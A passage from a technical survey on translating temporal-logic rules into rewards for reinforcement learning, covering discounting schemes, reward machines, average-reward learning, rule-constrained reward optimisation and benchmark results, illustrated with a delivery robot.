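$$V(s)=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)+\gamma\displaystyle\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,V(s') & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting,}\\[2mm] \displaystyle\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,V(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Setting V to 1 everywhere solves these equations in every environment, even one with no accepting states. Bozkurt and colleagues warned about this problem for the sink scheme. If every estimate starts at 1, undiscounted Q-learning can never lower any of them.

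Xuan and colleagues prove that the true solution is the only one that is 0 in every final component without accepting states. Their proof considers the run only when it visits accepting states. The discount γ applies exactly once between one visit and the next. For any two solutions that meet this condition, the equations therefore imply that their largest difference at accepting states is at most γ times itself. Because γ is less than 1, that difference must be 0. The values at all other states then follow from where the run goes next.

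These components depend on the policy, which is why Xuan and Wang left value iteration and Q-learning for future work. Suppose the robot's policy is to return from the door and stay at the charger, which gives the door a value of 0.9. If the policy changes to waiting at the door, the door becomes a final component without accepting states, and its correct value is 0. But its equation is now V = V, so updates leave the estimate at 0.9. Starting every estimate at 0 doesn't prevent this, because the estimate has already risen by the time the policy changes.

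How large the error can get depends on the form of the reward. If the sink gives a reward of 1 on arrival, the estimate for waiting can get stuck too high, as it did at the robot's door. Hahn and colleagues describe a similar example in which each accepting transition gives a reward of 1 instead, and the estimates almost surely grow without limit. Eventual discounting uses a normalised reward of 1 − γ, so each update is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1. Estimates that start in this range stay there, but they can still settle on a wrong value.

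One remedy is to restore a small discount at the remaining steps, as in the two-factor scheme. Hahn and colleagues justify this with a classical result on *Blackwell-optimal* policies, which stay optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. In a finite MDP with bounded total rewards, such a policy also maximises the undiscounted total. The general upper bound on the threshold is too close to 1 to be of much practical help. For an MDP with three states and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the bound is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻²³. In their experiments, Hahn and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99999 and found that lower values gave very similar results.

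## Does average reward repair what discounting breaks?

The discounted schemes described so far all need a parameter above a threshold that depends on the unknown environment. An alternative is to drop the discount and average the reward over the whole run:

$$g_\pi=\liminf_{N\to\infty}\;\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\Big].$$

The lower limit (lim inf) keeps g defined even for policies whose running average never converges. No finite stretch of the run affects g, so early rewards count no more than late ones.

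For the rules F d and G ¬w, this average equals the satisfaction probability. Suppose the robot earns 1 on every step that its automaton spends in *delivered*. The probability of having delivered by step t rises towards the probability of ever delivering, and the running average tends to the same limit. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any goal set and avoid set that the process cannot leave. The reliable 50-step corridor therefore scores 1 and the risky shortcut scores 0.8. If the robot instead earns 1 on every step in *dry*, a policy that is certain to get wet at step 500 scores 0.

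### Why a reward for each visit still fails

For G F c, a reward of 1 per charger visit makes g the fraction of steps spent charging. This gives 1/2 for the safe charger and α for the risky one, so the learner still takes the risk when α exceeds 1/2. The naive discounted scheme approaches the same comparison as γ tends to 1.

Changing the size of the rewards does not help. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* with an example, adapted here to the robot. The robot can drive to a fixed charger, which it reaches with probability p and can then use at every step, or wait where a mobile charger comes by with probability ε at each step. If p = 1 and ε = 0, only driving satisfies the rule, so a step at the fixed charger must earn more than a step of waiting when no charger comes. If p is just below 1 and ε just above 0, waiting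 satisfies the rule with certainty and driving does not, but driving still has the higher average reward because the mobile charger comes so rarely. No choice of rewards is right in both cases, and the designer has to choose without knowing p and ε.

Rewarding the robot for being inside an accepting end component fails for another reason. If the trip between the door and the charger were perfectly safe, both places would belong to the same accepting end component, and the robot could wait at the door forever and still earn the full reward.

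### A reward that depends on the transitions seen so far

Le and colleagues use a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that reads the run and outputs a reward at each step. Alur and colleagues had proved that, for a rule like G F c, no single machine reading only labels works in every environment. They left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could work.

Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Every accepting end component contains a smaller one with exactly one permitted action per state. A robot that follows those actions keeps returning to every state of the smaller component, including an accepting one. The designer picks a collection of these small components and assigns one action to each state in them. The robot earns 1 per step in these states as long as it takes the assigned actions, but once it deviates,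 it earns 0 forever.

Every run then has an average reward of either 1 or 0. At the safe charger, the cooling step gives the same reward as the charging step, so the two chargers score 1 and α, which are their satisfaction probabilities.

If the designer does not know the possible transitions, the machine has to record them. Its state is a triple (q, f, E), where q is the automaton's state, f is a flag that reads "on course" or "off course", and E is the set of product transitions seen so far. The robot earns 1 for a step if the flag reads "on course" and its current state lies in one of the small components of the graph E. The machine then updates:

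- If the transition is new, the machine adds it to E, sets the flag to "on course" and works out the components again.
- If the transition is already in E but the robot deviated from the assigned action, the flag changes to "off course" and stays there until a new transition appears.

Suppose the robot returns from the door to the charger and then goes back to the door. Both transitions are new and earn no reward. E contains no slide into the wet zone, so the door and the charger now form a closed loop with an accepting state in the recorded graph. Each further step around the loop earns a reward of 1.

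On a later return the robot slides, and the machine adds this new transition to E. "Return" can now lead out of the loop, so the loop is no longer an end component, and the rewards stop. The robot earned rewards for a component that does not exist, but only for finitely many steps, so endless shuttling has an average reward of 0, which equals its satisfaction probability. This remains true even if only one return in a thousand fails, a case in which the sink scheme scored 0.909.

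Le and colleagues prove that, whatever the transition probabilities, every policy that maximises this average also maximises the satisfaction probability. The proof has two parts:

$$g_\pi\le P[\pi\models\varphi]\ \text{ for every } \pi, \qquad\text{and for every } \pi \text{ some } \pi' \text{ has } g_{\pi'}\ge P[\pi\models\varphi].$$

The first part holds because a run that repeats the same actions forever will, with probability 1, reveal every transition those actions can cause. A loop that keeps earning reward is therefore a real end component. Together, the two parts imply that a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

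The first inequality makes g ≥ q useful as a constraint, because any policy that meets it has a satisfaction probability of at least q, even if the policy randomises or uses memory. Eventual discounting cannot guarantee this without a bound on the visits made by failing runs.

The constraint can be too strict, however, because some satisfying runs earn no reward. Suppose the robot shuttles once without sliding and then stays at the charger forever. If the machine has assigned "go to door" at the charger, staying there counts as a deviation. This strictness can also make separate translations of an objective and a constraint fail together.

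### Finding the best average with discounted learning

The record E can only grow, so after each new transition the product can never return to states with a smaller record. Most average-reward algorithms with convergence proofs assume a structure that such a product generally lacks. Le and colleagues instead solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k they run a discounted learner with a PAC guarantee, using discount factor 1 − 1/k, error tolerance 1/k and maximum failure probability 1/k².

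For a fixed policy, the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ tends to the average reward as γ tends to 1. The rest of the proof resembles the one for Palasamudram and colleagues' staged algorithm. Eventually both the error in this approximation and the permitted error are small compared with the gap between the best and next-best average rewards. From then on, every successful round yields an optimal policy, and with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

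The method still depends on an unknown threshold. The rising discount factor eventually passes it, but the learner cannot detect when this happens. Palasamudram and colleagues criticise the method for this and for having no implementation. They also describe its guarantee as convergence in value only, but the theorem is stronger and gives exactly optimal policies from some round on.

The argument also relies on a finite list of candidate policies. Under a constraint, the best policy may not be stationary. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* that solving a sequence of constrained discounted problems then need not lead to the best policy.

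The record also adds many states to the learning problem. With n possible transitions, E can take up to 2ⁿ values. The robot's example has six transitions and so at most 64 values, but an environment with 100 transitions could have about 10³⁰. A single run passes through at most n + 1 of these values, but a standard learner treats each one as a separate state and has to learn about it separately. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs no record and only one more state than the automaton.

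### Learning in one uninterrupted life

These discounted learners also need a simulator or a person to return the robot to its starting point. In 2022, Kazemi and colleagues proposed a method for an agent that learns in one continuous run, without resets. They assume that the environment is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. This assumption rules out the permanent wet zone but allows one that the robot can eventually leave.

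Even in a communicating environment, the automaton can trap the robot. Under the rule "park at the charger for good or stay away for good", the robot commits to one option by jumping and can't switch afterward. Kazemi and colleagues add a *reset* action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the robot where it is. A reset earns a negative reward c, an accepting transition earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The product is then communicating, because the robot can travel to its starting place, reset the automaton and reach any state of the product from there. Finitely many resets don't affect whether a run satisfies an absolute liveness rule, because a satisfying run still satisfies the rule when any finite prefix is added before it.

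This is the same reward per visit that failed for the two chargers. It works here because, in a communicating environment, the highest achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness rule is either 0 or 1. If an accepting component exists, the agent can reach it with certainty. The agent may still choose a different component because it prefers frequent visits, but it no longer accepts a risk of failure to get them.

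The reset penalty c must be large enough. Suppose the rule is to keep charging and keep delivering, and the automaton accepts each charge that follows a delivery, as well as the first charge after a reset. With c = −0.5, a robot can sit at its charger and alternate between charging and resetting, which earns 0.25 per step. A ten-step round of charging and delivering earns 0.1 per step. Kazemi and colleagues prove that any c below −1/p_min works, where p_min is a lower bound on how often a policy that keeps resetting does so. This bound depends on the environment, so the method replaces an unknown discount factor with an unknown penalty.

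They learn the policy with Differential Q-learning, which also maintains an estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After each step it computes

$$\delta = r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α and η set the step sizes. Subtracting r̄ removes the false value for waiting that troubled undiscounted Q-learning. A wait at the door earns 0 and leads back to the door, so its correct value is r̄ below that of the best action. Waiting therefore cannot tie with returning when the best average is positive.

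The method converges to a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability, under conditions on the step sizes and on how often the agent tries each action. The original proof also requires the average-reward Bellman equation to have a unique solution up to a constant. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) extends convergence to environments that also contain states the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, 2024) gives a similar extension for a related family of algorithms. The later journal version by Kazemi and colleagues covers such environments for rules that also remain satisfied when any finite beginning is removed, such as G F c but not F d.

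The link between average reward and satisfaction holds only for deterministic stationary policies on the product. Under the parking rule F G c, a robot could park for one step, leave and reset, park for two steps, leave and reset, and so on. Its average reward tends to 1, the same as for parking forever, so a threshold on the average would admit this policy even though it breaks the rule.

The average-reward method also doesn't cover the robot's full rule, because G ¬w is not an absolute liveness property. Kazemi and colleagues suggest using F φ in place of an arbitrary rule φ, but replacing G ¬w with F G ¬w would allow any finite number of wet steps.

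### Adding a separate average reward

The journal version also maximises a separate average reward, or *mean payoff*, among the policies that best satisfy the rule. The best policy may need infinite memory. Suppose the robot must keep returning to its charger but gets a reward of 1 for each step it works elsewhere. If it works for k steps between visits and each visit takes two steps without reward, its average is k/(k + 2). An average of 0.99 requires k = 198. To reach an average of 1, the robot must keep lengthening its working periods, which takes infinite memory.

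Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the reward machine. While the bit is 0, the robot earns the separate reward, and at each step the bit changes to 1 with probability β. Once it is 1, every step carries a penalty until the robot takes an accepting transition, which sets the bit back to 0. Resets remain available but carry a large penalty. For any permitted loss in average reward, a small enough β and then a large enough reset penalty give a policy that best satisfies the rule and comes within that loss of the best average.

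To remove the remaining loss, they keep the learned policy and lower β towards 0 during the run. Their theorem allows any sequence that tends to 0, but some sequences shrink too fast. With β = 2⁻ⁱ at step i, the machine calls the robot back at most once on average over the whole run, so a robot that prefers work would eventually stop charging. Setting β = 1/i avoids this because the calls never stop.

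### Benchmarks without and with resets

Kazemi and colleagues tested the basic average-reward method on ten communicating environments against Q-learning with the sink scheme and the two-factor scheme. For each method and environment, they sampled 200 parameter settings and trained each for 10 million steps without restarting the environment. On many environments, no setting of the older schemes produced a policy that ever satisfied the rule. On every environment, at least one setting of the average-reward method satisfied the rule with probability 1, though many of its settings did worse.

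The older schemes in this comparison lacked both the average-reward criterion and the reset action, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Without a reset, a learner stuck in part of the automaton will fail under any criterion. A discounted learner with the same reset action would have shown how much averaging contributes.

The older schemes also learned optimal policies when they could restart the environment, but the average-reward method learned without restarts. The table shows training times in seconds for five of the ten environments, after Kazemi and colleagues tuned every method by hand.

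| Environment | Product states | Average reward | Sink | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Average reward was fastest on three of the ten environments and slowest on three others, including the two largest. The default penalty of −1 was enough on eight environments, but *adverse* needed −150.

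The version with a separate reward was tested on seven small problems whose products had 8 to 896 states. Every learned policy satisfied its rule with probability 1. Six came within 0.004 of the best average reward, and the seventh fell short by 0.1.

### Which method fits which robot

| | Le and colleagues | Kazemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | All omega-regular properties | Absolute liveness properties |
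| Environment | Any finite MDP | Every state reachable from every other |
| Extra memory | Up to 2ⁿ records for n transitions | None, or one bit with a separate reward |
| Restarts during learning | Needed | Not needed |
| Experiments | None | Ten environments, and seven with a separate reward |

Kazemi and colleagues' method is the practical choice for a robot that can recover from every mistake and must learn while operating, provided the designer can find a suitable penalty. A robot that can get permanently stuck needs the more general translation. How hard that translation is to use depends largely on whether an engineer can list the possible transitions beforehand. With such a list, the reward machine is small and its average reward never exceeds the satisfaction probability. Training remains the harder part, because the discount factor must still rise towards 1.

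## How is reward optimised when the rule comes first?

Most of the methods described so far only maximise the probability of satisfying the rule. Two of the constraints introduced for the delivery robot also allow a separate objective, but the rule takes strict priority. In 2022, Voloshin and colleagues minimised a cost among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, and in 2024, Zeitler and colleagues maximised a discounted reward among those that satisfy the rule with probability one.

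### A best policy need not exist

Zeitler and colleagues' problem may have no solution, even in a deterministic environment with three states. In a robot version of their example, the robot starts in a hall. It can go to a workshop, where it earns a reward of 1 and must return to the hall on the next step, or to the delivery point, where it earns nothing and stays for good. The rule, F d, requires the robot to deliver eventually.

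The robot earns reward only by postponing the delivery, and the rule allows any finite postponement. If it makes k trips to the workshop and then delivers, it earns 1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on up to step 2k − 1. Its discounted return is

$$\gamma+\gamma^3+\dots+\gamma^{2k-1}=\frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{2k})}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With γ = 0.9, the return is 4.16 for 10 trips, 4.67 for 20 and 4.73 for 30. The returns approach γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74, which a robot earns if it works forever and never delivers.

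A robot that delivers at step T loses the rewards it would have earned at steps T, T + 2, T + 4 and so on by working forever. These are worth γ^T/(1 − γ²) in total. This loss is positive for every finite T, so any policy that is certain to deliver has a positive expected loss, even if it uses randomness or memory. The value 4.74 is therefore a supremum that no admissible policy attains.

Safety rules behave differently, according to a theorem that Miller and colleagues published in 2024 and Zeitler and colleagues cite. If some policy is certain to stay within a given set of states, then a deterministic stationary policy earns the most discounted reward among all such policies. This is because deleting the states from which the robot cannot be certain of staying safe, along with every action that might lead to one, leaves an ordinary discounted problem in which every policy obeys the rule.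 Such a problem always has a deterministic stationary solution.

The difference comes from bad prefixes. If the policies in a sequence are all safe and agree with a limiting policy for longer and longer, the limiting policy is safe too. Any violation would occur at some finite step, and policies late in the sequence would break the rule at that same step. A failure to deliver has no such step. Each policy "make k trips, then deliver" satisfies F d, but the limiting policy as k grows never delivers.

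Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, had avoided the difficulty in the same problem by considering only deterministic stationary policies on the product MDP. There are finitely many of these, so one must be best. In the hall, however, such a policy has to make the same choice on every visit. The only one that satisfies the rule delivers at once and earns 0, while the supremum is 4.74.

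Their method needs known transition probabilities. It describes a policy by two sets of numbers. The first is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state, which determines the reward. The second is the expected undiscounted number of times in a copy of the product that adds Hahn and colleagues' random exit to a sink. The policy reaches that sink with certainty exactly when it satisfies the rule with certainty, whatever the exit probability.

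Both sets obey linear equations, but the requirement that they describe the same policy is not linear. Kalagarla and colleagues enforce it with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, so they have to exclude randomised policies. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which can take exponential time to solve.

### Follow the reward, then the rule

Since the supremum may not be attainable, Zeitler and colleagues look for a policy that satisfies the rule with probability one and whose reward is within ε of the supremum. They first delete every product state from which no policy satisfies the rule with probability one, and every action that might lead to such a state. Let π_r be a deterministic stationary policy that maximises the discounted reward on the remaining states and actions, and let π_φ be one that satisfies the rule with probability one from every remaining state. Their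 solution, π_k, follows π_r for the first k steps and π_φ from then on.

This policy is certain to satisfy the rule. After k steps the robot is still in a state from which π_φ is certain to succeed, and the Büchi condition on the product does not depend on any finite beginning of the run.

For the reward, we can add a constant so that no reward is negative. Let r_max be the largest. A policy that satisfies the rule with certainty has no chance of entering a deleted state, so no admissible policy can earn more than π_r. The switching policy earns everything that π_r earns in the first k steps, so its loss is at most

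$$\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{t}\,r_{\max}=\frac{\gamma^{k}\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{which is at most } \varepsilon \text{ if}\qquad k\;\ge\;\frac{\log\big(r_{\max}/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)} .$$

The published proof has the inequality for k the wrong way round, but the argument needs it in this direction.

For ε = 0.01, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives k = 66. In the workshop example, 60 steps are enough because the robot earns a reward only at every second step. Reducing ε to 0.0001 raises k only to 110. Raising the discount factor has a larger effect. With ε = 0.01, k is 917 for γ = 0.99 and about 11,500 for γ = 0.999. When the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds both π_r and π_φ, so the construction takes polynomial time.

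Zeitler and colleagues also prove that a randomised stationary policy can do as well. For any policy, a classical theorem gives a stationary one with the same discounted return. In each state, the stationary policy chooses an action with probability equal to the share of discounted visits to that state on which the original policy chose it. The harder part of their proof shows that this stationary policy still satisfies the rule with probability one.

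The two versions can behave very differently. The policy that makes 30 trips and then delivers becomes one that delivers with probability 0.00034 on each visit to the hall. The first delivers at step 61, while the second makes about 2,900 trips on average before it delivers. Both earn 4.73, because a discounted return with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything that happens after the first hundred steps.

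This weakness comes from the problem itself, because the closer a policy gets to the supremum, the longer it postpones the delivery. π_φ also ignores the reward after the switch, because all later reward together is worth at most ε. Under the charger rule G F c, a policy that is nearly optimal by the stated criterion might have the robot work for 66 steps, then drive to the charger and stay there forever, which few owners would want.

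With average reward, the robot has to combine work and charging forever. In Kazemi and colleagues' example of working between charger visits, a policy with infinite memory attains the best average, whereas in the workshop example no policy attains the best discounted return.

### Costs that reward haste

Voloshin and colleagues use the example of a data packet that must travel safely from one computer to another to illustrate why a separate rule is needed. On one route, a hacker always reads the packet and then passes it on. On the other, the hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise it arrives unread, so only this route can deliver it safely.

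Suppose the designer leaves out the rule and compares average costs, with a cost of R per step once the packet has arrived and S per step once the hacker has stolen it. The first route averages R and the second pS + (1 − p)R. The second has the lower average cost only if S < R, so the designer would have to assign a higher cost to an arrival than to a theft. Adding a cost for reading the packet would not help either, because reading lasts only one step and has no effect on the average.

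With the rule in place, Voloshin and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\max}}\; J_\pi+\lambda\,g_\pi ,$$

where Π_max is the set of policies with the highest satisfaction probability. J is the expected total cost before the run settles into its final component, g is the average cost per step after that, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the second term. Both terms cover only the runs that satisfy the rule. A robot that gets stuck and wastes energy for the rest of its life therefore adds nothing to the cost.

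Every step must have a positive cost. This removes the incentive to postpone, because waiting now adds cost instead of reward. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) studies a simpler version of the problem. Among the strategies with the best chance of reaching a target, it minimises the expected number of steps on the runs that get there. A strategy has the best chance only if it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable probability. At the robot's door, waiting and returning both keep this probability at 0.9, so both remain available, and the robot returns at once because that takes the fewest steps.

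A smaller version of the existence problem remains in the average cost. Suppose the accepting component contains two loops. A short one takes two steps, costs 4 per step and misses the accepting state. A longer one takes three steps, passes through the accepting state and costs 4 + 7 + 7 = 18. If the robot takes the longer loop with probability x on each round, its average cost is

$$g=\frac{8(1-x)+18x}{2(1-x)+3x}=\frac{8+10x}{2+x}.$$

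An even mix costs 5.2 per step. Voloshin and colleagues give 5 for a similar example because they weight both loops equally despite their different lengths. With x = 0.01 the cost is 4.03, and the designer can bring it as close to 4 as they like by making x smaller. At x = 0, however, the robot never visits the accepting state and breaks the rule, so no stationary policy that satisfies the rule attains 4.

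### LTL Constrained Planning

Voloshin and colleagues' algorithm, LTL Constrained Planning, works on the product MDP and uses a simulator that can sample any action in any state. It has three stages:

1. **Find the accepting components.** The algorithm samples every action in every state until it knows which transitions are possible, for which it needs a known lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability. A graph search then finds the largest end components, and the algorithm keeps those that contain an accepting state.
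2. **Plan a cheap policy inside each one.** The algorithm looks for the lowest average cost, using the most favourable transition probabilities that are consistent with its samples. It then adds a small probability η of taking a random permitted action. This makes the agent visit every state in the component infinitely often, including an accepting one.
3. **Plan a cheap route to a component.** The algorithm treats the components as destinations and charges λg_i for arriving at component i, where g_i is the average cost from the second stage. It then minimises the expected total cost of getting there.

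The output is a single policy that follows the planned route to an accepting component and then switches to that component's own policy. Voloshin and colleagues bound in advance the number of samples needed to ensure, with high probability, that the policy's satisfaction probability and cost are both within chosen tolerances of the best.

In the third stage, a run that gets stuck would accumulate costs without limit. The algorithm therefore caps the cost of any state at V̄/ε_φ, where ε_φ is the permitted loss in satisfaction probability and V̄ exceeds the cost of any successful route. The cap also puts the rule first, because a policy that lowers the probability of success by more than ε_φ adds more than V̄ to its expected cost, which is more than it could save on the route.

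Voloshin and colleagues prove this for a value of V̄ that grows exponentially with the number of states. For ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, that value is about 11 billion times the largest cost per step. They say a large value is enough in practice, and they used values between 10 and 150.

Zeitler and colleagues object that this algorithm may not return a policy that is certain to satisfy the rule, even if one exists. For example, suppose the robot has two routes to the charger, each step costs 1, and λ = 1. A corridor takes 50 steps and always works, while a shortcut takes 5 steps but leaves the robot stuck once in 200 times. With V̄ = 60 and ε_φ = 0.01, getting stuck costs 6,000. The corridor's expected cost is 51 and the shortcut's is about 0.995 × 6 + 0.005 × 6,000 = 36, so the algorithm chooses the shortcut. The shortcut's failure rate of 0.5% is within the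 tolerance, so the guarantee holds. A designer who wanted certainty would need a smaller tolerance, such as ε_φ = 0.001, which raises the cost of getting stuck to 60,000 and makes the corridor cheaper.

A different failure occurs when the route to one accepting component passes through another. Suppose a nearby charger costs 5 to reach and 10 per step to use, and a better one beyond it costs 20 to reach and 2 per step to use. With λ = 10, the totals are 105 and 40. But the basic algorithm treats both as destinations, so the robot stops at the first and never reaches the second. Voloshin and colleagues fix this by planning a route for every possible set of destinations and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. The number of samples needed stays within the same order of magnitude, but ten components require solving 1,023 planning problems. They expect that a polynomial-time version exists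 but leave it for future work.

### Pacman, Mountain Car and a very slow loop

Voloshin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a version of Pacman with a 5-by-8 grid. The agent has to collect food eventually and avoid a ghost forever. The ghost takes the shortest path towards the agent with probability 0.4 and moves at random otherwise. In theory, the algorithm needs about 350 samples of each state-action pair just to find the accepting components. In the experiment, it found a good policy after 11 samples of each pair, or about 66,000 samples in total.

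LTL Constrained Planning was compared with Hasanbeig and colleagues' learning method, both in its original form and with lower costs for progress through the automaton. The satisfaction probability rose towards 1 much faster under LTL Constrained Planning than under either version. So that success could be measured, a run counted as satisfying the rule if the agent had eaten the food and survived for 100 steps, which means the experiment tested a rule with a deadline.

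The second experiment used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag on a hill. The car's position and velocity are continuous, so Voloshin and colleagues divided each into 32 intervals, which gives 1,024 states. Their algorithm again reached a satisfaction probability near 1. The original version of the comparison method failed to learn, but a version that assigned lower costs when the car gained speed did fairly well.

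Both experiments gave every step a cost of 1, so the algorithm was searching for a fast way to satisfy the rule. Neither experiment tested how it handles a cost that conflicts with the rule.

In another environment, a robot has to walk between an office and a coffee room forever. With a constant cost of 1 per step, all policies have the same average cost, so standing still is as good as walking. The learned policy mostly stood still and occasionally took a random action. It satisfies the rule with probability one, because the random actions eventually take the robot round the loop, but Voloshin and colleagues warn that a single loop may take exponential time.

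Exponential times arise when several rare actions must occur in a row. Suppose the lowest-cost behaviour always returns the robot to where it was, the next room is four steps away, and each needed step has a 2% chance of occurring at random. All four then occur in a row about once in six million attempts.

Voloshin and colleagues suggest two remedies. The designer can lower the cost of policies that reach accepting states quickly, which cannot endanger the rule because the algorithm treats cost and rule separately. The designer can instead write the timing into the rule. They tried the second by requiring the robot to reach the office in one step and then alternate between the rooms every five steps. The learned policy completed a loop every ten steps. But a rule with such a deadline is a safety property, which an ordinary cost could have enforced.

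### Turning the constraint into a late penalty

The switching policy needs a known model, because the designer has to compute π_r and π_φ separately. For unknown environments, Zeitler and colleagues reduce their problem to maximising a single discounted reward. They add a step counter to the product state and change the environment in two ways:

- From some step o onwards, each visit to an accepting state moves the run into a success layer with probability ξ. The environment works as before in that layer.
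- If the run has not reached the success layer by a later step m, it receives a penalty p at that step.

All other rewards stay the same. The theorem covers policies that may use the step count for the first k steps but depend only on the state after that, as the switching policy does. Such a policy keeps visiting accepting states if it satisfies the rule, so it almost always reaches the success layer before step m. One that might break the rule has some chance of getting stuck where there are no accepting states, and then it receives the penalty.

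To set the parameters, let D = γ^m p be the penalty's discounted value. Let u be a lower bound on the chance that an inadmissible policy gets stuck early, and let e be an upper bound on the chance that an admissible policy misses the success layer. The proof needs

$$D\,(u-e) > \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D\,e<\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The first condition makes breaking the rule lose more reward than any policy could gain. The second keeps the accidental penalties of good policies small. The designer can choose D first, then make m large enough to bring e down, and finally set p = D/γ^m. A policy that maximises the new reward then earns within ε of the supremum. If its return falls below a certain threshold, no policy satisfies the rule with certainty.

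In the workshop example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the numbers are still manageable. An inadmissible policy never delivers, so u = 1, and D = 11 is enough. With k = 73, ξ = 1/2 and m = 90, the penalty is 11/0.9⁹⁰, or about 144,000, and the counter increases the number of states from three to nearly 280.

Random transitions make the requirements far stricter. The proof's bound on u is the probability of the least likely path of about k steps. If some transitions have probability 0.1, the bound can be around 10⁻⁷⁶, and D has to grow in proportion. The theorem therefore shows that suitable parameters exist but does not provide usable ones.

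No penalty can follow once a run has entered the success layer, so a learner that can see the counter throughout could satisfy the rule until then and abandon it afterwards. The theorem excludes such policies by limiting memory, but a standard learning algorithm could still learn one.

### Aircraft and satellites

Zeitler and colleagues tested a simplified form of the reduction in simulated flight. An aircraft follows a leader and chooses at each step between two controllers. It earns a reward of 1 each time it uses the experimental controller, which flies closer to the leader. In the first task, it has to reach a target region without getting too close to the leader. The second task adds two obstacles. In the third, two aircraft must both enter the same region infinitely often without colliding, so they have to take turns. Each time both have visited the region, the episode ends in success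 with a fixed probability; otherwise, both must visit again.

In the experiments, the penalty is set so that its discounted value at the end of the episode equals the largest total reward possible. With γ = 0.995 and episodes of at most 400 steps, this is a penalty of about 1,485 with a discounted value of 200. It deters a policy that is certain to fail. But a policy that fails in 1% of episodes loses only 2 on average, so the learner will accept that risk for any gain in reward above 2.

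The learners were neural networks trained with three standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) used the shaped reward, which includes the penalties. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) kept the original reward and treated violations as a cost with a budget. The baseline was PPO with penalties for unsafe behaviour only. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of the maximum reward, followed by the percentage of episodes that satisfied the whole rule.

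| Method | One aircraft | One aircraft with obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.4 / 2 | 94.3 / 20 | 99.2 / 0 |
| Shaped PPO | 53.1 / 100 | 89.2 / 100 | 59.4 / 100 |
| Shaped SAC | 48.7 / 100 | 92.8 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| CPO | 40.5 / 100 | 24.3 / 0 | 22.6 / 12 |

With two aircraft, shaped SAC earned the full reward but never sent them towards the target, so it never satisfied the rule. It settled on this policy very early in training, which Zeitler and colleagues see as a possible sign of too little exploration. CPO sent both aircraft into the region, which sometimes succeeded and otherwise broke the safety rule.

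Shaped PPO was thus the only method to succeed on all three tasks, and it gave up a good deal of reward to do so, except on the task with obstacles. These figures are for the best policy from each training run, which Zeitler and colleagues chose by success rate. They averaged their training curves over 100 random starts. If the success rates also come from 100 episodes, a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, so it isn't enough evidence that a policy satisfies the rule with probability one.

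The comparison with CPO is uneven. Because CPO needs more computation per step, it trained for about 2 million steps, while the others trained for about 8 million. Zeitler and colleagues report that it had levelled off on two tasks and that its reward had stopped rising on the third, so longer training might not have helped. The cost limit may have mattered more than the shorter training. Each violation incurred a cost of 1, and the listed limit was also 1. If each episode incurred the cost at most once, a policy trained with CPO could break the rule in every episode and stay within the limit.

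In the last test, a satellite had to move to a larger orbit using as little thrust as possible. Here the learner chose the amount of thrust from a continuous range, and random exploration almost never reached the target orbit. Zeitler and colleagues therefore scaled the penalty by the remaining distance to the orbit, so that near misses received a smaller penalty. Shaped PPO found policies that completed the transfer, though many of the policies it produced during training did not.

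The best policy used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum. When an obstacle satellite was in the way, the best policy used only 37% more. An obstacle cannot make the transfer easier, so the difference reflects variation between training runs. Zeitler and colleagues suggest that the penalty for missing the orbit was so much larger than the penalty for thrust that the learner had little incentive to save energy.

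## What changes when a rule must hold with at least a given probability?

When the rule takes strict priority, the agent may not accept even a tiny avoidable risk of breaking it, however much it would gain. A threshold permits such trades up to a limit. Wagner and colleagues study this form of constraint with a second rule as the objective, so the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;P[\pi\models\varphi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P[\pi\models\psi]\ge q .$$

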